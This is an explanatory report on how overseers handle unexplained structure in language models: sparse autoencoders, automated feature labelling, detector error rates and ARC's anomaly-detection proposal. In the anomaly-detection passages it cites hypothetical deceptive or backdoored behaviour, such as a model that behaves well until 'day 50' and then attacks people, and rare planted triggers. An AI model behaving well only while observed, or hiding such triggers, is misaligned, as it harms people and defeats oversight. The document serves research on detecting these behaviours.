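# How developers and overseers respond to unexplained structure inside deployed AI models

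## What counts as unexplained inside a model, and why it might signal risk

Large language models are neural networks that learn to produce text from very large collections of examples. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets billions of internal numbers that no person chose. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and almost never do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reconstruct those mechanisms afterwards by breaking the network into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guess. Any of these steps can fail, so even a closely studied model contains structure that nobody can explain.

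Whoever is responsible for a model with unexplained structure has to decide what to do about it. The decision depends partly on cost and partly on whether the lack of an explanation is a sign of danger.

### Activations, features and the remainder

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each word or piece of a word, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer takes as input. In a large model, the list contains thousands of numbers. Individual positions in the list seldom have a clear meaning, and many respond to several unrelated things.

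A more useful unit is the feature, a direction in the space of activations that represents one property of the text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives a familiar example from a network that has turned words into lists of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives the list for "queen", as if one direction represented royalty and another gender. When several features are present, the network adds their directions, each scaled by the feature's strength. A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out a computation.

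Features are hard to find because networks store more of them than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but stored extra ones along overlapping directions when they were usually absent, an arrangement called superposition. The overlap reduces accuracy somewhat, since a reading of one feature picks up traces of those it overlaps with, but the loss is small if those features rarely appear together.

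The standard tool for undoing this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) lists the method's assumptions: that the model computes features at all, that each is a single direction, that the model combines them by addition, and that only a few are active at a time. *Mood Matters* (2026) sets out the arithmetic in two steps. The autoencoder first computes feature strengths f = σ(Ex + b) from an activation x, where E and b are learned and σ is a nonlinear function. It then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Df + c, where the columns of D are the feature directions. Training rewards a close match between x̂ and x, and penalises the number of active features. The difference, x − x̂, is the unexplained remainder.

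Take an activation of only three numbers, (5, 4, 2), and a dictionary of four features, two of them active. Feature A has direction (1, 0, 0) and strength 2. Feature B has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and strength 5. Then:

(5, 4, 2) = 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 2)

The two features reproduce (5, 4, 0). If none of the four directions has a component in the third position, the 2 there is the remainder. Its squared length is 4, against 45 for the whole activation, so the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 4/45, or about 0.91, assuming the average activation is zero. In practice, researchers compute this fraction over many inputs. The two features also overlap. Measuring the activation along A's direction gives 5, although A's strength is only 2, because B points partly in the same direction and contributes the other 3.

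### Three things "unexplained" can mean

Writers use "unexplained" to describe a feature that no one has labelled, the part of a model's activity that an analysis doesn't account for, or an unfamiliar mechanism. A model can have any of these without the others.

Suppose that feature A fires only on French text, while feature B fires on a recipe, a court ruling and a line of code with nothing obvious in common. B belongs to the dictionary and helps to rebuild the activation, but it has no good label. Researchers usually have another language model write the labels, with mixed success. *Mood Matters* warns that the features an autoencoder learns are not all guaranteed to have an interpretable meaning. Labels that look good can also prove inaccurate on closer inspection. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God", which could fire on any vaguely religious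 or awe-inspiring passage and on some with no logical connection to the idea.

The remainder differs in that it has no feature to label, and researchers have nicknamed it "dark matter". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, collect the published figures and caution that they measure different things. Anyone reporting an unexplained percentage should therefore say what it is a percentage of. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in a middle layer. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, a fitted curve puts the unexplained share at 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317), where n is the number of features in the dictionary. This gives about 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million. The curve never falls below 18.6%, though that floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes anyone measured. A study of another model counted influence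 rather than variance, and found that 39% of the weighted paths from input to output ran through the remainder. Researchers studying Claude 3.5 Haiku counted prompts, and judged their explanations satisfying for about a quarter of them.

A model uses an unfamiliar mechanism when it reaches a particular output for a different reason than usual. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. Its paper *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the idea with a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it has worked out internally.) A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. On a set of trusted examples, it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond stays where it is. If a thief swaps in a fake or tampers with the cameras, the model may predict the same picture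 for another reason, and inspecting the picture won't reveal the change. A detector would take the explanation for the model's predictions on the trusted examples and test whether it also accounts for the new prediction.

In an interview with Filan (2023), ARC researcher Mark Xu discussed a hypothetical model that checks every day whether day 50 has arrived, behaves well if it has not, and attacks people if it has. Training stops at day 40, so the check gives the same result throughout training. On day 50 the result changes, and a detector could flag that change without anyone knowing what the model is about to do.

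Unlike labelling, a detector that compares a model's internal activity with its activity on trusted examples can work without anyone understanding the mechanism. If a routine answer uses dozens of unlabelled features that were just as active on the trusted examples, the detector should not flag it. It should flag a circuit that never ran as a whole on a trusted example, even if every feature in the circuit has a clear label.

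### The hope of a complete list

Elhage and colleagues wanted to explain everything inside a model so that they could be confident it would never deliberately deceive or manipulate. Testing cannot provide that confidence because it covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. A complete list of the model's features might, because one could check that none of them produces harmful behavior, including behavior nobody had thought to test for. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls this enumerative safety and describes it as an ambitious dream that its method might be a step toward. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, wrote that a complete set of features "might give one a hook to enumerate over", and called the idea vague and highly speculative.

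Even in its original form, the check had to do more than look for a feature marked "deception", because a model that can follow the plot of a crime novel needs to represent deception somehow. Elhage and colleagues make this point in a footnote and suggest a subtler claim, that the features for deceptive behaviour take no part in certain circuits. A list of the model's features would therefore also have to record what each one feeds into. Superposition, in which feature directions overlap, makes even the list hard to compile. Without overlap, one could find a feature, subtract it, and search what was left, but when directions overlap, the subtraction disturbs other features too.

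If the goal is to explain a model fully, any gap looks like a risk. A single exception disproves a claim about all features, so a list that covers 99% of them cannot rule out a dangerous feature in the remaining 1%. Laboratories have since moved away from that goal, as the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* recounts for one team, but the intuition that gaps are risky remains. It conflates two claims: that nobody can rule out danger in the part they have not explained, which is true almost by definition, and that danger is more likely there than elsewhere, which needs evidence.

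### Whether a gap is evidence of danger

Bayes' rule gives the form that the evidence has to take:

odds that an unexplained feature is dangerous = odds that any feature is dangerous × (share of dangerous features that go unexplained ÷ share of harmless features that go unexplained)

If dangerous and harmless features are equally likely to go unexplained, the lack of an explanation is not evidence that a feature is dangerous. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model has 100,000 features, of which 100 are dangerous, and 30% of the harmless ones (29,970) go unexplained.

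| Dangerous features that go unexplained | Dangerous features among the unexplained | Chance that a given unexplained feature is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 of 29,980 | 0.03% |
| 30% | 30 of 30,000 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90 of 30,060 | 0.3% |

The starting chance that a feature is dangerous was 0.1%. In the top row, where researchers have searched for dangerous features and explained most of them, a missing explanation slightly lowers that chance. In the bottom row it triples the chance, which still leaves more than 300 harmless features for every dangerous one. Tripling is close to the maximum, because when 30% of harmless features lack an explanation, the ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, even if every dangerous feature lacks one too. A missing explanation can therefore be strong evidence of danger only in a model where missing explanations are rare.

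But the bottom row also puts 90 of the 100 dangerous features in the unexplained part. That should make anyone who wants a guarantee very worried, but it gives little basis for deciding whether to act on one particular feature. Much of the disagreement about unexplained structure seems to come from people treating these two questions as one.

The best reason to expect a ratio above 1 is that current tools miss rare things. Shi and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, then trained dictionaries of 3,200 features to recover them. When some directions occurred far more often than others, two common types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. A planted behaviour that waits for an unusual trigger is very rare. If the trigger never occurs in the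 text researchers study, its feature never fires, and they have nothing to label. Xu's day-50 check is rare too, because training would have removed misbehaviour that occurred often.

Most rare structures inside a model are harmless. Elhage and colleagues mention that language models know about people with only modest public presences, including themselves, who presumably appear in fewer than one in a million pieces of text. A LessWrong comment on the page *paper superposition memorization and double descent* describes toy networks that combine normal mechanisms with hard-coded special cases that rarely activate. Some of these cases appear to be just memorised training examples, although the commenter adds that alarming mechanisms presumably have to form somewhere in training too. Strange structures aren't necessarily harmful either. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned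 to do modular addition (clock arithmetic) using a Fourier transform, a method that researchers recognised only in retrospect.

Some of the remainder comes from the autoencoder rather than the model. Shi and colleagues note that one common training penalty shrinks feature strengths, so an autoencoder can find the right direction and still reproduce it too weakly. Other features curve through the space, and a dictionary of straight directions can only approximate them. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a simple linear formula applied to the original activation predicts about half of the remainder and over 90% of its size. They also found that larger autoencoders mostly struggle with the same passages as smaller ones. This looks more like a systematic limit of the tool than a collection of hidden mechanisms. *Resurrecting the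 Salmon* (2025) also supports this view. It found that autoencoders trained only on clinical text left a smaller remainder on such text than general-purpose ones did, with less linear structure in it, so part of what the general-purpose ones had missed was ordinary medical content. Neither result shows that the remainder is safe, because a dangerous feature could be perfectly predictable, and Shi and colleagues stress that predictable structure need not be interpretable.

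Size is a poor guide as well. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports experiments, which Shi and colleagues summarise, that split the internal representation of a concept into a small part tied to the words the model might go on to produce, and everything else. The small part held 6 to 7% of the variance. When the experimenters exchanged it for the corresponding part of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Exchanging everything else, more than nine-tenths of the variance, did so in 5%. Features outside the small part mostly tracked syntax and bookkeeping. So a large remainder may do very little in a given task, and a small one may do a lot. (The models are proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.)

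These experiments didn't count dangerous features, so they can't establish the ratio. They support the weaker conclusion that rarity makes dangerous features more likely to be unexplained, along with an enormous number of harmless ones. A ratio well above 1 would need a cause more specific to danger, such as training that rewards concealment.

The ratio also depends on which text the researchers use. The interpretability company Goodfire recently argued that single neurons are much more readable than most researchers had assumed, and reported that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomed the work but asked which prompts Goodfire had used, since explanations matter most for jailbreaks, gibberish and other unusual inputs. Researchers might be able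 to explain a model almost fully on ordinary text but hardly at all on the text that triggers the behaviour an overseer fears.

### Five responses, and the price of false alarms

An overseer who finds something unexplained can respond in five ways. Flagging means marking the output or session for attention while the model keeps running. Investigating means having people or other models find out what the structure does. Steering or removing means changing the activations directly, by pushing them along some direction or setting a component to zero, whether or not the overseer fully understands the structure. Replacing means running a more readable model in place of all or part of the original. Withholding release means keeping the model from users until somebody has an explanation. These responses are easy to combine. For example, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) proposes using an anomaly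 signal either to filter out odd episodes or to trigger a closer investigation. ARC suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case, but concedes that even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic in some high-stakes settings.

All five have a downside when the alarm is false, so detectors' error rates matter. Recall is the share of bad cases that a detector catches. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports its complement, the miss rate, which is the share of bad cases missed. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. Most detectors produce a score, and moving the threshold trades one error for the other. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

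None of these measures depends on how common bad cases are, but the usefulness of an alert depends heavily on it. Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are bad, and has a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector catches 90 of the bad sessions but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred alerts is real. This is true even though an alert multiplies the odds that a session is bad by 90 (0.9 ÷ 0.01), which makes it a far stronger signal than a missing label could be in the example above.

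Catching all 100 bad sessions would raise the share of real alerts only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alerts and raise the share to 47%. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor. Benchmarks can make a detector's alerts look more reliable than they would be in real traffic by including a much higher share of bad cases. If 8% of sessions were bad, the same detector would be right in 89% of its alerts. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes that 8% rate in testing whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen. Even so, none of the models it tested met its lenient standard of at most 25% misses and at least 70% correct alerts.

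Whether 111 false alarms for each real one is too many depends on how much damage a missed error does and how much a needless check costs. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) works through a customer-service system in which a missed error costs 50 dollars and a needless check by a senior employee costs 42 cents. At those prices, the detector in the example prevents 4,500 dollars of damage and requires about 4,240 dollars of checking, so it just about pays for itself. A dangerous session could do vastly more than 50 dollars of damage, which favours tolerating more false alarms. But the calculation assumes that reviewers stay alert through ten thousand cases and that an alert triggers only a review. If each alert blocked a user or halted the model, a false alarm would do much more harm.

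Xu proposes lowering anomaly detectors' false-positive rate by using more trusted examples. If a detector flags only mechanisms that never occurred in a million trusted sessions, and new sessions come from the same source, false alarms should occur in roughly one in a million sessions. In the example, that would mean about one false alert instead of 9,999. But new sessions may differ from the trusted ones, as Xu acknowledged with a harmless case. If every date in the trusted examples falls before 2023 and the model is still running in 2024, the detector may flag every session in which the current date comes up, simply because that date is new.

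## Labelling features by machine, and what stays unexplained

A dictionary of a million features is little use to an overseer until somebody works out what the features stand for, and no team could read through that many by hand. Since 2023 researchers have used language models for most of this work. A program first runs the model under study over a large body of text and records where each feature fires. A second language model, the explainer, reads some of the passages that made a feature fire and writes a short label for the feature. A third model, the scorer, uses the label to predict where the feature fires in new passages. The label's score rises with the accuracy of these predictions.

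### OpenAI's first attempt

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this procedure at OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a language model then four years old. A neuron is a single unit of a layer and outputs one number. To score a label, GPT-4 used only the label to guess how strongly the neuron would fire on each token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the real values, so 1 meant they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 meant the label was no help. Later work calls this scoring method simulation.

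Over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of labels scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Scores rose when GPT-4 thought up counterexamples and revised its labels, and when a stronger model wrote the labels. People still wrote better labels than GPT-4 did.

Even the good scores overstated how well the labels fit, because they mostly reflected the passages on which a neuron fired hardest. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the same labels more strictly. They checked whether each neuron fires on all texts that mention the labelled concept and on no others, and whether the model uses the neuron to handle that concept. Even the labels in which GPT-4 had most confidence had high error rates on the first test,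 and the second test found that the neurons had little or no causal effect.

### Cheaper scores, and how far to trust them

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to produce a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced it with easier tasks and labelled sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens of web text, then showed the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, forty short passages for each feature, marking the words on which the feature fired. One feature fired in "want to quickly circle back", in "were forced to retreat" and on the word "regression", and the explainer labelled it as words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

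In the detection task, the scorer picks out the passages on which the feature fires. In fuzzing, it receives passages with some words marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. A third method, embedding, uses a small model to turn the label and the passage into lists of numbers, then measures how similar they are instead of relying on the scorer's judgement. Paulo and colleagues calculated the cost of each method and compared its scores with ratings from human judges.

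| Score | Cost per 100,000 features, using Llama 70B for all but embedding | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |

Paulo and colleagues estimated that labelling a million features would cost $200, while checking those labels by detection scoring would cost about $5,900.

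The base-rate problem from the previous section also affects detection scores, because the test contains a far higher share of firing passages than real text does. For example, a scorer using a label might pick 80 of 100 passages on which the feature fires and 10 of 100 on which it is silent, which is 85% accuracy. But according to Paulo and colleagues, a typical feature fires on less than 0.01% of text, or at most 100 passages in a million. Over a million ordinary passages, the scorer would find 80 of those 100 and wrongly pick about 100,000 others. So a label can score well and still be almost useless for predicting when its feature will fire in normal use.

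The score also depends heavily on how researchers run the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) took features from two language models and varied four things that ought not to matter much: the collection of text, the random draw of passages from it, the explainer, and the wording of the label. For each score, they calculated the share of the variation that came from lasting differences between features. This share is 1 if each feature gets the same score every time, and they count anything under 0.5 as poor. When only the random draw changed, the share for detection was 0.18 on one model and 0.07 on the other. The ten best-labelled features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in the next about as much as expected by chance.

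The scores of individual features rose and fell from one collection of text to another, but the average changed little. On the smaller model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different collections, including Wikipedia and computer code. That may be why Paulo and colleagues, who compared overall scores, found that the choice of text made little difference.

Detection was still the steadiest of the four scores van der Ben and colleagues tried. Fuzzing was the least steady, because rewording a label was enough to change its score. This is a problem because fuzzing came closest to human judgement in the earlier comparison. They tested at most a few hundred features per condition with one scoring model, so the exact figures may not apply to other set-ups. But if an overseer runs the procedure once and lists the badly labelled features, many are probably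 on the list only because of which passages were sampled. They propose repeating the run with fresh draws of passages and reporting how well the results agree.

### What a low score can mean

Some features will score badly no matter how often one repeats the test. OpenAI's original work listed several possible causes, and later studies have added more. These causes call for different responses, so it is worth trying to tell them apart before treating a feature as suspicious.

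The simplest cause is a poor explainer, or one given too little information. Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer passages of only 32 tokens, and expected it to miss features that depend on a longer stretch of text. Labels it wrote from the strongest examples were specific but failed on weaker firings, while labels written from the whole range of examples were sometimes too vague to mean anything. Nick Cammarata, one of the OpenAI researchers and now at Goodfire, describes a neuron in a recent model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. In his account, which thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, the addresses turned out to be encoded "pr" words, and the Bengali also translated to "pr" words. An explainer that could not decode the addresses would have reported a meaningless mixture.

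A feature may have several meanings, in which case a single label will either leave some out or be too broad to be useful. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several language-model agents to break a neuron's activations into simple components, group these by meaning, and revise the explanation as they check it against the activations. If each group gets a good label, the feature's low score came from using only one label.

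A label may also fail because the explainer is given only the texts that activate a feature, not the feature's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, and its label scored 0.6 on detection, where guessing gives about 0.5. They therefore tried labelling features by their effects. They turned a feature up, let the model write, and tested how much the resulting text helped a scorer predict the label. Features that did badly on fuzzing did slightly better than average on this test, so some features that a standard run leaves unlabelled are easy to describe from their effects on the output.

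Other features hardly ever fire. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% did not fire once in the 10 million tokens, which left the explainer with no examples for around 20,000 features. When the researchers switched to text closer to the autoencoder's training data, the share fell to 1%, or about 1,300 features, so it depends more on the text than on the model. Still, the feature for a hidden trigger could be among those that do not fire on any of the text collected.

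Some features may represent concepts for which people have no word, a possibility OpenAI raised in 2023. This is hard to confirm, because researchers who can't find a description may not have tried hard enough. A well-known neuron in an image model fired on both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers cited it as an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata now thinks it fires on V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces also make it fire and that rounded shapes lower its activation. These results are better evidence than the description alone, since a clever enough person can find something in common between almost any two pictures.

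Finally, the feature may be noise. Van der Ben and colleagues cite work showing that autoencoders trained on identical data learn different features when their random starting values differ. A feature that appears in only one dictionary could be an accident of training with no counterpart in the model. Training a second dictionary is a fairly direct check, although the second one could also miss a real but rare feature.

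### What a high score can mean

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a control experiment to test whether well-labelled features need further attention. (A transformer is the type of network behind nearly all current language models.) They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced everything the models had learned with random numbers. They trained autoencoders on the original and randomised models, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each, and scored the labels.

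For the larger models, the randomised and working versions had very similar scores. A randomised model cannot predict text, yet a routine report on its features would look about as good as one on the working model. Most of the scores come from fuzzing, the measure that van der Ben and colleagues trust least, but detection gave similar results. The procedure can still give low scores. When Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, scores dropped to near chance.

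The likely explanation is that a random network still passes along information about which word it has received. An autoencoder can find a direction that responds to one word, and a label naming that word will be accurate. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature fired on. In the randomised models, features tended to fire on only one or a few tokens, in both early and late layers. In the trained models, they fired on more tokens with each successive layer, as expected if later layers handle more abstract concepts. The label scores did not reflect this difference.

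Overseers will find it hard to interpret a claim that "90% of features have good labels" without the same figure for a randomised copy of the model. If the copy scores 85%, most of the 90% comes from describing the input text rather than what the model learned. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider in the smallest models, so the control has to be the same size as the model under study.

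A label can also correctly describe when a feature fires but leave out what the model does with it. OpenAI's example was a neuron that fires on full stops, which would get the same label whether it made the next word start with a capital letter or helped to count sentences. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives a real case from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" both in a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John, so someone searching such descriptions for hacking tools would have no reason to pick it out.

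### Goodfire's case for single neurons

The work so far treats the dictionary as a necessary first step, because single neurons seemed too muddled to label. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues supported that view with tests in which neurons scored well below autoencoder features. Several groups challenged it in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a circuit built from neurons needs no more parts than one built from autoencoder features. That October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata went much further and argued that modern networks were never tangled in the way researchers had believed.

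Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The audit counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, as two "poles", because each may have its own use. Roughly 90% of poles had one main use, about 7% had two related uses, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. By comparison, the 2023 OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent muddle to growth during training. For example, a neuron that began by firing on the letters "iy" came to fire on "diy", and then on "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

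The jump from 1.7% to 90% compares different models as well as different methods. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata returned to the old GPT-2 model with new tools and judged about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons to have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, but changing the definition of "one main meaning" could shift the figure a good deal more. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines it too loosely, and Cammarata agrees that the figure depends on the threshold for weak firings and on what counts as one thing.

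*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion, followed in November with tests that depend less on anyone's sense of what belongs together. Research agents (language models that can run experiments) wrote descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also switched neurons off and substituted values that a model guessed from the descriptions. For strong firings, this repaired 73% of the damage that any substitution could have repaired. The second test is more persuasive because repairing the network's output requires roughly correct values. In the first test, even a vague description will often be enough, since random text is usually about something else.

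Goodfire pruned the weakest 92% of activations, which raised prediction error by 2.9%. The pruning selects different neurons for each token, so a neuron it silences on one word may be essential on the next. The result therefore does not show that 92% of the neurons are idle. The model is also a mixture of experts. Each layer divides its neurons into groups, and a router sends each token to a few of them, while one shared group handles every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Goodfire kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the chosen groups and did not prune the shared group. Including the shared group, Goodfire kept about 18% of the active neurons.

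inneratom-ai then repeated the measurement on 23 open models, asking how many neurons each needs per token to stay within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 3% of those were of the kind that Cammarata could not explain (a figure from a different model, so this is only a rough guide), a reader of the largest model would face around 8,600 unexplained firings for every token it processes.

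Average prediction error is also a poor test for rare behaviour. If a mechanism matters on one token in a million, pruning could destroy it and the average would barely move. This makes the objection to Goodfire's choice of text a serious one. Besides the jailbreaks and gibberish mentioned earlier, testingthewaters suggests trying puzzles whose rules appear only in the prompt, tokens known to make models malfunction, and the system prompts and constitutions that developers emphasise in training. In the same post, testingthewaters proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone. The findings of van der Ben and colleagues give independent grounds for concern about the choice of text, though they are about autoencoder features.

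Goodfire's results seem to shrink the set of things that nobody can label. Because neurons are parts of the model itself, they also don't leave the unexplained remainder that a dictionary does. Shone and Dunlap add some support, finding that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons picked for the purpose generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Labelling every part would still not explain how the parts combine. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

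### What the dictionary leaves over

Researchers who do use a dictionary are also left with the unexplained remainder, which better labels cannot reduce. Engels and colleagues tested whether it consists of features too rare for the present dictionary, which a larger one would pick up. They split the remainder into two parts. The first, which they call linear error, can be predicted by multiplying the activation by a fixed matrix. The rest is nonlinear error. In the three-number example from the previous section, the activation (5, 4, 2) left a remainder of (0, 0, 2). A matrix that copies the third number and sets the others to zero would predict that remainder exactly, so all of it is linear error. But if the autoencoder had got the strengths of two overlapping features wrong, by an amount that depended on what else was active, no fixed matrix could fully predict the error.

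The linear share of the remainder ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary, and it fell as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the nonlinear error stayed at roughly the same share of the original activation across dictionaries of very different sizes, provided the same number of features were active at once. Larger dictionaries reduced only the linear error. Engels and colleagues infer that the missing features are in the linear part. Their fitted curves also suggest that even a very large dictionary would leave some linear error.

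They checked the inference by training new autoencoders on each part separately. The one trained on nonlinear error reconstructed it less well and found features that were harder to interpret. Yet when they put each kind of error into the running model, both harmed its predictions in proportion to their size. So an overseer cannot ignore the nonlinear part, although it probably contains fewer undiscovered features than the linear part. Searching more carefully for the right feature strengths reduced the nonlinear error only slightly. Predicting it from the features of earlier layers worked better, which suggests that a dictionary for one layer misses structure that those features partly capture.

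A larger dictionary is therefore worthwhile for an overseer who wants to find more features, but it adds labels to write and check, and it will still leave some structure unexplained. When the features have to stand in for the network, that unexplained structure also makes the substitute perform worse than the original. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 instead translated whole activations into free text, without a dictionary.

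Sparse autoencoders are supposed to learn features that rarely fire, but every dictionary contains a few that are active much of the time. These are hard to label from the passages on which they fire, because those passages look like text in general. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) sorted them by what they do and found several recognisable kinds. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others carry the topic of a stretch of text, promote words that begin with a particular letter, or follow a word's part of speech. One group has little effect on which word comes next but regulates how evenly the model spreads probability across the possible words. An overseer who removed all of these features as unexplained, or as flaws in training, would have removed working parts of the model.

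### The price of looking at everything

Suppose, for illustration, that a dictionary has a million features, automated labelling leaves 10% of them without a usable label, and a person needs ten minutes to look at each of those. Reviewing these 100,000 features would take a million minutes, or about 16,700 hours, which is more than eight years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. At an assumed $50 an hour, the review would cost over $830,000, compared with roughly $6,000 for the automated labelling and scoring at the prices Paulo and colleagues gave.

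The return on this spending depends on how many of the features are dangerous. If one unlabelled feature in a thousand is dangerous, the same as the starting rate in the previous section's example, reviewers would spend about 167 hours for each dangerous feature they came across. They would also have to recognise it in ten minutes, after an explainer with forty examples had failed to describe it. Research agents like Goodfire's could do much of the reviewing. At an assumed dollar per feature, they would cut the cost to $100,000, but somebody would still have to decide what to do about the features that the agents couldn't explain either.

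Unstable scores make the total harder to estimate. In the worst case, two runs of the labelling procedure would each mark 10% of the features as unlabelled, with no more overlap than chance. Reviewing every feature that either run marked would take about 31,700 hours for 190,000 features, while reviewing only those that both marked would take about 1,700 hours for 10,000 features. The second policy is clearly better if most low scores are accidents of sampling, and a few extra runs cost only thousands of dollars. But it could miss a feature whose label scored well once by chance.

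Reviewers can also reduce their work by reading fewer activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or other routine matters. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried averaging the model's activations over each turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. With 50 features active per token, a 500-token reply gives 25,000 feature activations to read, whereas the averaged version gives 50. A judge model preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. They were less useful for identifying which of ten turns they came from (74% correct against 95%), because averaging obscures specific words and phrases. A trigger that consists of one odd phrase could therefore disappear in the average.

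Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, save effort by reversing the usual order. They first work out which features contribute to a behaviour of interest, then label only those. This makes sense for an overseer who already has a worrying output to explain, since most of the million features will have had nothing to do with it. It helps much less when searching for a behaviour that nobody has yet seen, because there is no output from which to start pruning.

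## EleutherAI's test of flagging answers produced for unusual reasons

Feature labels are useful only if somebody can interpret them. In 2022, Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, proposed an anomaly detector that would not need this interpretation. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, then tested simplified versions on language models it had trained to answer oddly in response to a cue. The detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic but little better than guessing on some other tasks.

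### ARC's proposal

The proposal has three steps:

1. Collect trusted cases in which the model behaves well for the right reasons, and find an explanation of how its weights produce that behaviour.
2. When the model gives the same kind of output on a new input, work out how much of that output the explanation accounts for.
3. Flag the output if the explanation accounts for too little of it.

An unusual input should not be enough to trigger the flag. If the model processes it in the normal way, the output should pass.

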